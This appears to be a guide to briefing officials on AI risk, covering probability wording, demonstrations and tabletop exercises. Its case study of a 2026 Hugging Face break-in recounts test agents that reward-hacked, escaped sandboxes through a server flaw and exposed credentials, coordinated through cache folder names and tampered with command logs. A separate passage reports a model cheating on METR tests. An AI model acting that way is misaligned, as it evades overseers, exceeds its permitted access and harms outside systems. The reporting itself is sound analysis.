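A critic can also dispute the second premise, because strict standards have drawbacks. For example, a slow drug regulator keeps good treatments from patients as well as bad ones. An official who accepts the whole argument still doesn't know which standards to adopt.

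A comparison works best when it fits what the briefer is asking for. Crash investigations suit a request that companies report incidents, and drug trials suit a request for independent tests before release. Torres's handout includes a riskier comparison, "A restaurant owner has more legal obligations than an AI developer." It is riskier because AI developers have to obey laws on contracts, privacy and dangerous products, as well as some state laws on AI. His narrower claim that there are no federal safety requirements for AI development is easier to defend.

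### Recorded incidents

An incident has a date, a place and people who can confirm it. It can also impress an official whose only experience of AI is a chatbot writing a dull speech. García Martínez cites a 2024 study by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and brings a newspaper article about it.

A single incident doesn't show how often such incidents happen, and researchers often produce them under artificial conditions. Details also change in the retelling. Torres's handout attributes a sandbox escape to Anthropic's "newest AI" on the first page and to "an earlier version" on the third. An official will want to know which it was, because the company may have fixed the problem before release. Before using an incident, a researcher should find out what instructions the system had, which safeguards were off and whether anyone outside the company has checked the story.

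García Martínez uses signatures, mechanism, analogy and incidents together, so we can't tell from the share of lawmakers who backed her campaign which of them worked. Experiments can test messages separately. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more in any case.

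A researcher who describes a distant danger probably won't make the listener forget nearer ones, but the evidence for this comes from experiments in which members of the public read headlines. The experiments didn't test conversations with officials, or whether people understood the danger better afterwards.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 August OpenAI published 37 pages on the incident and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published 91 more. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the outside analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

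A specialist might summarize both reports like this:

During ExploitGym evaluations, which were run without the filters used in production to limit cyber misuse, AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model broke out of their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. They got network access to the outside by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a shared Artifactory server, which stores software packages, and coordinated through folder names in the server's cache. They used exposed credentials that granted write access, along with malicious datasets, to run their own code on machines supporting Hugging Face's live service. The behavior was reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score in ways the test's designers didn't intend. It was amplified by tasks that were impossible to complete and by large token budgets, which allowed the agents to keep trying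 for longer.

Every sentence is accurate, but an official would learn little from it. A campaigner in a hurry might try this instead:

> In July, OpenAI's most powerful AI tried to escape. Hundreds of copies worked together, hid this from the people overseeing them, and took over Hugging Face, a company central to the AI industry. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed. Next time the target could be the power grid, and no one would be able to stop it.

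A sound version for an official could read:

> In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its AI models could break into software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and the computers it used had no direct internet access. Some of the test problems were impossible. Copies of the models that couldn't solve their problems looked for ways to cheat. They left each other messages, found a flaw in OpenAI's systems and got online. About 700 copies then joined a break-in at another AI company, Hugging Face, to help them cheat. Many wrote in their notes that this was outside their task, but outside investigators found no copy that warned a person. In July, Hugging Face said it had found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI staff had noticed similar behavior in June and let that test continue. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI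 to read the records.

The sound version leaves out Artifactory, the software store the agents used to get online, because no decision an official might make depends on its name. It keeps the fact that safeguards were missing, because the official will wonder whether a product on sale could do the same. It also keeps the impossible tasks, because they explain why the agents looked for another way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

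The phrase "to help them cheat" fits two competing accounts of what the agents wanted. OpenAI concluded that they wanted solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify cheats. It didn't, so they could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out.

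The campaigner's version goes wrong in nearly every phrase.

| Overstatement | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "Decided to escape" | The agents wanted a passing score, and getting online was a means to it |
| "Hid their tracks from their human overseers" | They mostly tried to fool automated checks, with only rare and weak signs of hiding from people |
| "Took over Hugging Face" | They gained deep access to some internal systems and copied four private collections of code |
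| "Nobody at OpenAI had noticed a thing" | An alert on 27 June led staff to agents that were already misusing the software store |
| "No one will be able to stop it" | Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI shut down the main model by 25 July |

An account can also mislead by sounding too mild. OpenAI (2026) titled its first notice "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation," which does not reveal that OpenAI's own models were the intruders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks," a phrase that could also describe a trivial error.

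The last sentence of the sound version matters because the outside check had limits. Wijk and colleagues agreed on the questions with OpenAI in advance, and OpenAI could remove unpublished information, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyze the records, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

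The incident doesn't show that the models wanted freedom or power for its own sake, or that they would have resisted a shutdown. It isn't direct evidence about human extinction, and it doesn't show how a commercial product would behave. OpenAI later found that its usual product settings could make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely, but the tests were preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself.

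Agents had been looking for ways out during training since May, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run. It would therefore be just as wrong to call the incident a freak result of one badly designed test.

### Misunderstandings to expect

García Martínez argues that to deceive people, an AI system only has to work out that its developers' preferred method isn't the best way to reach its goal. Some officials assume it also has to be conscious or evil. Some orchids attract pollinators by looking like female insects, without any plan to deceive them. In July, agents testing ways to fool the scorer tampered with the records of their own commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. A researcher can describe this without taking a position on what, if anything, the agents felt.

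The instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified flaw. One agent carried on after writing, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Some people mistakenly believe that the AI didn't know it was doing anything wrong, and an early article in Fortune (2026) said almost exactly that, a month before the full reports. Other agents held back. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this manipulative.

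An official who believes that a company's board will always stop a dangerous project is assuming that the board will hear about it in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, it was on-call staff who decided to let the test run. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand that the agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI did eventually shut the model down. A board's decision can also be reversed, as when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and he was back within five days. A fair reply to the official is that companies sometimes stop a dangerous project, but perhaps only after it has done harm.

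People may also conclude that nobody is to blame if the AI acted on its own. Phrases such as "the AI decided to escape" make this conclusion more likely because they leave out the company that built the test and switched off the safeguards. Clayton disagreed in October, saying "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk.

A few officials accept the danger and give up. García Martínez describes one objection, that governments can't even get videos of suicides off the internet and so have no hope of managing something as powerful as AI. She replies that governments should act now because nobody can uninvent a technology after its release. But the official doubted that rules would work at all, so an example of a rule that has worked would be a better answer than a reason to act quickly.

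### The trap in "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI." He had complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake," according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy papers, but its text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, doesn't require agencies to change older documents or contracts.

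Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* points out that the order gives the new term the old legal meaning of "artificial intelligence." The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. A spam filter arguably fits that definition, but researchers still use the new term for a far more capable kind of AI that nobody has built.

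When a writer and a reader define superintelligence differently, the reader can mistake one proposal for another. The handout Torres wrote in April proposes a ban on superintelligence. An official who follows the new usage could read that as a ban on all AI, including America.gov, the government's new website for questions about public services, which the White House has described with the new term. The official might also reply that super intelligence is already here and has caused no catastrophe.

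A researcher writing to a federal agency should therefore describe the thing before naming it:

> Several companies are trying to build AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental work. Nobody has done so yet. Our proposal applies only to such systems, not to everything the September order calls "super intelligence."

Draft bills should keep "artificial intelligence," because the order doesn't change the wording of statutes or bind Congress. The legal term could still change. The order gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and say whether it should replace the existing one, so anyone drafting a bill should check for the proposal. Searches of government websites need both terms, since older pages still say "AI." The abbreviation "SI" is best avoided with intelligence analysts, who have long used it to mark secrets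 that come from intercepted communications.

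## Stating probabilities and uncertainty

An official who reads that "a catastrophe is unlikely" can infer a different probability from the one the researcher meant. Words such as "unlikely" and "possible" don't sound technical, so neither person thinks to check what the other means by them.

### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate that called a Soviet bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility." A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the planner because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the other members of the board that had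 approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this with a chart. Their first version had eleven phrases, which made finer distinctions than the evidence could support. The second had five: "almost certain" meant about 93 percent, "probable" 75, "chances about even" 50, "probably not" 30 and "almost certainly not" 7, each with a margin on either side. They reserved "possible" for important events that analysts couldn't put odds on, and didn't want analysts to put "serious" or "distinct" in front of it.

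Some colleagues laughed at the chart. Others, whom Kent called the "poets," argued that it gave language a bogus precision. They also said that many readers are poets and will miss a writer's exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Kent said he deplored this but admitted it was true.

### How readers interpret the words

In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, CIA veteran Richards Heuer described a test of 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. The officers read sentences that were identical except for the probability phrase, and wrote down the percentage they thought each one meant. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about other phrases. The group was small, but inexperience can't explain the disagreement.

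Writers also misunderstand each other. One analyst wrote in an article that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week," and later said he had meant a chance of about 30 percent. The colleague who helped him write it thought the chance was about 80 percent.

Heuer thought readers interpret a vague phrase to fit what they already believe. An ambassador who reads that there is "little chance" of an attack on the embassy may take it to mean one in a hundred and do nothing, or one in four and call for more guards. Similarly, an official who thinks warnings about AI are mostly hype can read "a real possibility of losing control" as confirmation that the risk is tiny.

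The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines its probability terms in a table, so psychologists could compare readers' interpretations with the official meanings. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment in which 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences from a climate report, a few of them slightly altered, and estimated the probability its authors had in mind. One group got no help, and another could open the panel's table at any time. A third group saw the panel's numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

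The panel uses "very unlikely" for chances below 10 percent. Volunteers who read the term in sentences without numbers gave a median estimate of 33 percent for it, compared with 17 percent for those whose sentences included the numbers. A table of the official definitions helped little on its own. For the four main terms, it raised the share of volunteers' ranges that fitted the definitions from 6 percent to only 14 percent.

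*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports the same pattern in a much larger study, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the probability terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, and adding numbers beside the words improved their understanding. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people in which numbers, with or without words, also worked better than words alone.

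The participants were mostly members of the public, and none of the studies asked officials about AI. But officials have less time to look up a definition than volunteers in an experiment do. A glossary at the back of a briefing is therefore unlikely to be enough, and the number should appear next to the word it defines.

### The American and British scales

American analysts must choose their probability terms from the scale in ODNI's Directive 203. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

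| American terms | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
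| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The British scale deliberately leaves gaps between its ranges to avoid a false impression of accuracy, according to Defence Intelligence (2023), so an exactly even chance has no British term. The American ranges touch, so a 20 percent chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely."

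US intelligence analysts would call a 15 percent chance of catastrophe "very unlikely", and their British counterparts would call it "highly unlikely". A busy minister who reads either phrase will probably move on to the next item. But Britain's National Risk Register, which the government uses to plan for emergencies, would put 15 percent in the second highest of its five likelihood bands, which runs from 5 to 25 percent. The same risk could therefore look negligible in an intelligence assessment and pressing in an emergency plan.

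The experiments with climate reports complicate this, because readers there took "very unlikely" to mean a higher chance than the authors intended. But the researchers had asked those readers to give a number, which ministers are not asked to do. Wording can also affect how much scientists seem to agree. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, found in eight experiments with 4,150 participants that people sensed less scientific agreement behind an outcome described as "unlikely" than behind one with "a small probability." Kent similarly warned that an analyst who calls an important 30 percent chance "improbable" will probably sound more negative than intended.

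The bands are also too wide for stating the probability of a catastrophe. "Very unlikely" covers both 5 and 20 percent, and a British "remote chance" covers both one in 25 and one in a million.

### What to write instead

A researcher who thinks the chance is 15 percent should give the number, the period, the consequence and the confidence behind the estimate. The figures here are invented:

> There is about a 15 percent chance, or one in seven, that by the end of 2036 people will lose control of an AI system and it will kill more than a million people. This is the median estimate of twelve specialists, whose answers ran from 2 to 40 percent. We have low confidence in this estimate because nothing similar has happened and the specialists relied on judgment more than data.

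The example uses "one in seven" because most people grasp odds more easily than percentages, as Heuer points out. It gives the confidence level in a separate sentence, as Directive 203 requires. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information, the quality of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. A researcher can help them by saying which of these lowers confidence. In the example, the main weakness is the information.

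An American analyst who uses the estimate must translate it into the official terms. The researcher can suggest wording that keeps the number, such as "very unlikely (about 15 percent), but more than a million people would die." If an editor deletes the number, the reader will still see why the risk matters.

### Time spans

A probability means little without the period it covers, because the same risk gets very different labels over different periods. Suppose a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening over ten years, and the yearly chance is constant. The chance of avoiding it for all ten years is 0.9, which is the yearly chance of avoiding it raised to the tenth power. The yearly chance of disaster is therefore 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05 percent.

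| Period | Chance at the same yearly rate | American term | British term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.05% | Almost no chance | Remote chance |
| 10 years | 10% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| 30 years | 27% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 60 years | 47% | Roughly even chance | Realistic possibility |

Someone can truthfully quote the first row to calm a minister or the last row to alarm her. The fair choice is the figure for the period the decision covers, such as the years a new law would take to have an effect.

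Adding up monthly or yearly chances overstates the chance that an event will happen over a longer period, though the error is small when the chances are small. Heuer made this mistake when he wrote that a 5 percent monthly chance becomes 60 percent over a year. The correct figure is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46 percent, because the event can happen for the first time in June only if it didn't happen between January and May.

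A constant rate is also a doubtful assumption for AI. If models become more capable each year, the risk next year may be well below the ten-year average and the risk in 2035 well above it. A researcher who expects the risk to rise should give two estimates, for example the risk by the end of 2028 and by the end of 2036.

### An unstable measurement

Measurements can be as uncertain as forecasts. In June 2026, METR published time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model sometimes cheated on the tests, and its time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

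The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. A briefer who quotes only one of them is making a choice the official can't see. An average would be worse, since each figure answers a different question. Nor are the three figures a margin of error around one true value. A sound summary might read:

> In METR's tests in June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours, if cheating counts as failure. With other ways of scoring the cheating, the figure is 71 hours or over 270 hours. METR doesn't consider these figures robust, and its tests can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

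The figure that matters depends on the official's question. A department deciding whether to trust the model with its own software should look at the lowest figure, because it can't use work that only appears finished. An official worried about loss of control should care more about the cheating, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also trying to cheat on a test.

None of these figures can be compared with the half hour in the International AI Safety Report, because the half hour was for tasks that agents complete reliably, not just half the time.

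### Forecasts that seem to disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. In spring 2026, the median expert on its panel expected AGI in 2050. The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects AI to be able to do all the programming at an AI company around the end of this decade. These forecasts are about different milestones, but an official who hears both might assume that the experts disagree by twenty years.

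Much of that gap comes from differences in the questions. The institute's demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could take over a company's programming well before it could beat most judges or therapists at their jobs.

The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Half of 80 is 40, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The median answers to two questions don't combine exactly, but the estimate shows that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the panel's view.

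Some of the disagreement is real. Kokotajlo's group expects much broader abilities to follow soon after automated programming, which puts it far ahead of the panel's median. The institute itself has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A briefing could put it like this:

Forecasters disagree about the speed of AI progress, but they are often forecasting different things. One group expects AI to take over programming at AI companies by about 2030. A larger panel gave an 80 percent chance that AI will outperform nearly all professionals at desk work before 2100. Assuming this happens by then, the panel's median date is 2050.

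When survey answers vary widely, the spread belongs in the briefing along with the median. The median answer on loss of control in the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues was one in three, but reporting only that "experts say one in three" would hide how widely the answers varied.

### The New York hearing

On 5 October 2026, New York City Council members questioned AI companies about bills that would protect whistleblowers and create a city-run "kill switch" for AI. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath. SpaceXAI had received a subpoena but didn't attend, RTTNews (2026) reported.

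The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, replied, "I don't know," and added that she didn't think it mattered whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Dugan, who covered the hearing for the Wall Street Journal, quotes no figure from the other companies.

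"I don't know" is a defensible answer, since there is no agreed way to measure the risk. The rest of Dwyer's reply is weaker. A company that considers even 1 percent unacceptable, but can't tell whether the risk is 1 or 20 percent, can't show that it meets its own standard. Menin could have asked what evidence would persuade OpenAI that the risk was below 1 percent, and whether it had that evidence before its last release.

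Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, said he thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control to AI "on the current path," and that this "could end in human extinction." He made clear that this was his own judgment and that it assumed companies would carry on as they are. But "more likely than not" covers everything from 51 to 99 percent, and he gave no date. The phrase also applied only to loss of control. He said only that extinction "could" follow, a word Heuer notes can mean anything from 1 to 99 percent.

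A council member could easily have left believing that Coxon thinks extinction is more likely than not, which he didn't say. If someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance of loss of control, and a 30 percent chance that loss of control would lead to extinction, their overall estimate for extinction is 18 percent. A witness who has estimates for both loss of control and extinction should give both.

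### Are subjective numbers worth giving?

Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past cases, because there haven't been any. Any figure is therefore a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes a catastrophe will happen. Critics think giving such a figure implies knowledge that nobody has. British analysts express probabilities in words rather than numbers for this reason. According to the UK government, most of their judgments don't rest on quantitative data, so "55 percent" would look too precise.

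Numbers can also influence people who have no reason to trust them. Heuer describes an experiment in which students estimated what share of UN members were African. Those who started from an arbitrary 10 percent gave an average estimate of 25 percent, while those who started from 65 percent averaged 45. An official who hears "20 percent" from a researcher may stay close to that figure even after learning that it was a guess.

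People also repeat numbers without their caveats. Kent's office once had to produce tables on how a foreign country might divide its nuclear material among weapons that didn't yet exist. In case someone separated the tables from the warnings, the office printed a notice in red across the tables. A researcher can do something similar by putting "our guess" in the same sentence as the figure.

A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, objects on practical grounds. The writer says that a seven-point scale gets in the way of the quick calls and emails in which analysts often do their best work, and that analysts waste time debating whether something is likely or very likely. But the same writer uses a number to clarify a verbal estimate, explaining that analysts are "quite unlikely" to use the scale, meaning less than 30 percent of the time.

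One good reason to state probabilities as numbers is that "quite unlikely" is just as subjective as "30 percent" but harder to question. Heuer once argued with a colleague for months over whether an important source was probably genuine or probably under hostile control, before finding that they barely disagreed. When he asked for a number, the colleague said at least 51 percent for hostile control, and Heuer said at least 51 percent for genuine.

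Numerical probabilities also make it possible to check a forecaster's accuracy. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred different events a 15 percent chance, about 15 of them should happen. This method can't test a single forecast of catastrophe, but it can show how well the same person forecasts next year's AI incidents or test results, and an official can reasonably ask for that record.

Researchers can show how they reached a probability by breaking it into steps. If a disaster requires three things to happen and each has a 70 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. A fourth such step lowers it to about 24 percent. This corrects a common mistake, since people tend to judge a detailed story as more likely than the arithmetic allows. It can also make the estimate too low, because a disaster may happen in ways that the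 list of steps leaves out.

A single figure such as "14.7 percent" is much more open to the charge of false precision than a range such as "somewhere between 5 and 25 percent, in our judgment." Budescu and colleagues sensibly suggest that a statement should be only as precise as the evidence for it. Researchers who can't honestly give even a range should say so and explain why. They can still use the word "possible," without an adjective, as Kent wanted.

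Officials often need less precision than the argument implies. Suppose a testing rule would cost $2 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The rule pays for itself if that chance is above 0.4 percent a year, because half of 0.4 percent of $1 trillion is $2 billion. If Dwyer's three figures of 1, 10 and 20 percent had covered the next ten years, they would equal about 0.1, 1.05 and 2.2 percent a year. The rule would cost more than it saved at the lowest figure and would be well worth it at the other two. An official deciding on this rule would therefore need to know whether the ten-year risk is 1 percent or 10, but not whether it is 10 or 20.

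## Demonstrations and tabletop exercises

Officials can understand how likely a risk is and still misunderstand what it would look like. Those who know AI only as a chatbot, for example, will struggle to imagine it breaking into a computer, even after a good explanation.

A demonstration lets officials watch an AI system act. They can also change the instructions and see what the system does differently, which they can't do with a written account of an incident. But a demonstration only proves that something can happen under conditions the presenter chose.

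### Showing a system at work

On 24 February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that advocates AI safety laws, held an exhibition in the Rayburn House Office Building. Research teams from 14 universities brought working demonstrations. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and congressional staffers tried tools that designed new viruses, faked voices and "misrepresented drone deployments," according to the center's press release, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*. The release gives no success rates and doesn't explain what the teams had staged, or even whether the viruses were biological or digital. The center was confident that the exhibition would help motivate Congress to legislate, but the release came out too early to show whether it did.

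An honest demonstration needs a card beside the screen. Suppose a university team wants to show staffers that an AI agent may cheat when it can't finish a task. With invented figures, the card might read:

> In this demonstration, an AI agent gets a programming problem and an instruction not to open a folder marked "answers." We staged the test by picking a problem the agent can't solve and putting the answers within its reach. The computer has no internet connection. The agent opened the folder in 3 of 20 runs. We'll show you a recording of one of those 3, then a live run in which it will probably leave the folder closed. This model is a year old, and the same company's newest model left the folder closed in all 20 of its runs.

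A staffer who sees a recording of an agent cheating may think it always cheats, unless the presenter says how often it does. If the agent cheats in 15 percent of runs, a presenter who runs it ten times before the event has about an 80 percent chance of recording it cheating at least once (1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 0.80).

The newest model's better score could be luck, because an agent that cheats in 14 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of not cheating in any of 20 runs. The team should still test the newest model, because staffers will ask whether the company has fixed the problem. If the company has, the team should say so or choose another demonstration.

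Some results shouldn't appear on the screen, because visitors may photograph it and staffers can decide whether to require testing without seeing dangerous details. To show that a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, the team could ask a biologist to grade the model's answers beforehand and display only the grades. The handout should also leave out the wording that got past the model's safeguards.

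Fake voices are easier to demonstrate fairly because visitors can test themselves. A team could play six short recordings, three of them fake, and ask visitors which ones. Someone who guesses will get about three right, so visitors can compare their own scores with that to see how well they can tell, without taking the presenter's word for it.

### Three days at Stanford

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has run a multi-day AI boot camp for congressional staffers each summer since 2022. The first three camps drew 24, 32 and 27 staffers, and the parties were evenly represented in 2024, according to LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers*.

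Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the program for 10 to 12 August 2026, lists 24 staffers and 15 classes, all but one an hour long. The subjects include data, chips, health care, schools, energy, national security, law and AI agents. The program also includes visits to a robotics center and a particle accelerator. One class is about making AI safe and reliable, and none has loss of control in its title. The 2024 camp included a three-hour simulation of a National Security Council meeting, according to the syllabus attached to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Primary Trip Sponsor Form*, but the 2026 program has no such session.

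A camp gives teachers time to go back over a point, which a half-hour briefing rarely does. It also reaches people who draft bills. The 2026 list includes aides to Maria Cantwell, Jay Obernolte and Josh Hawley, all of whom have written AI proposals. Hawley's policy counsel says he is especially interested in AI alignment and control, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to stop them if they don't. A researcher deciding whom to brief could start with that list.

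The people who teach officials about AI have their own interests. In their welcome note, the hosts argue that American leadership in AI depends on sustained investment in academic research, and Stanford would benefit from that investment. One of the dinner speakers was Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

In 2024 Stanford HAI spent $1,618 on one House staffer's flight, ground transport, meals and three hotel nights, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2024). The House Ethics Committee approved the trip in advance. At that rate, travel for all 27 staffers would have cost about $44,000. The source of the institute's money is less clear. Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, an unsigned summary of a press report, names the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation as the main funder of an earlier camp.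 It also reports that the institute's policy director said his division takes no corporate funding.

Experts from Johns Hopkins also went to congressional staffers, meeting about 50 of them in Washington one Friday in July 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024).

### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, participants play roles and make decisions in a fictional crisis. RAND has designed a series of these exercises about advanced AI. Each lasts two hours and involves 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that RAND ran four times, starting in the spring of 2025.

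| Step | What happens | In Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Each player gets an office and represents its interests | Players are the president's senior security advisers. The facilitator plays the national security advisor |
| Scenario | An expert briefs the players and answers questions | A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it |
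| First decision | The players discuss options and recommend one | They advise the president on how to respond |
| Injected event | The facilitator adds news that changes the problem | A week later, investigators blame uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread worldwide and are seizing factories |
| Second decision | The players revise their advice | They decide what to do about an attacker with no known motive |
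| Debrief | The players judge their first decision in hindsight | They review their earlier advice. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis |

Notetakers record what the players argue about, what they wish they had and which plans they find missing.

The injected event should remove something the players were relying on. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, criminals exploit a fictional AI model that has government backing, so ministers have some influence over it. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safety limits becomes available for anyone to download. The players then have to find a response that doesn't depend on the first company's cooperation.

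A researcher can run a much smaller exercise. Suppose a department is considering whether AI companies should have to report loss-of-control incidents. Eight civil servants could spend an hour working out how to respond to a phone call from a company whose model has escaped its test environment. Halfway through, a journalist calls with a different account of the escape. The civil servants would soon find out whether anyone knows which minister to tell, or whether the department can demand the company's records. It helps if each of them writes down a decision before the discussion starts, so that the most senior person doesn't decide for everyone.

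### What happened in the exercises

All four Robot Insurgency groups worried about who had launched the attack. Players wanted a forceful response if it was China, including moves to deter action against Taiwan, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly if it was a rogue AI, and they couldn't do both. Every group also wanted to shut down infected machines without shutting down everything, but players doubted that the government could do this. They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centers and protecting military communications.

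Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four runs. RAND analysts and other researchers filled the rest, including 11 of the 12 places in one run. Other exercises involved more people in government. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-designed virus starts a pandemic. The 119 participants included senior officials. The European exercise had three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year.

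Intelligence Rising is a longer game about a race to build advanced AI. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as offering a treaty or stealing a rival's research, and divides its AI research effort among projects. Teams can keep these choices secret. The facilitator resolves all moves together, often with dice. The most advanced systems in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a dice roll helps decide whether these systems are safe.

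*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. Teams regularly stole AI models or research secrets from each other. Governments mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. Teams that fell behind often attacked the leader near the end. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or build the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one usually cheated. Facilitators almost always offered teams the option to delay the most advanced systems over immediate safety concerns. No team took it, although many players already knew about AI risks. The games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between rivals.

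### What exercises can and cannot show

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. When governments fall behind in the game, this is partly because of the rules. The designers also made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, so that players would conclude it might come sooner than expected. They later found the faster pace more accurate than their estimates, but players can't learn from a game which pace will prove right.

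RAND's scenario has the same limitation. The attacker's identity is unknown in the first turn, so players could hardly avoid discussing it, and the scenario itself raises the idea of shutting down digital systems, which every group then wanted to do. The groups' uncertainty about which systems the government could shut down is more informative, because a real department can look into that right away, whether or not such an attack ever happens.

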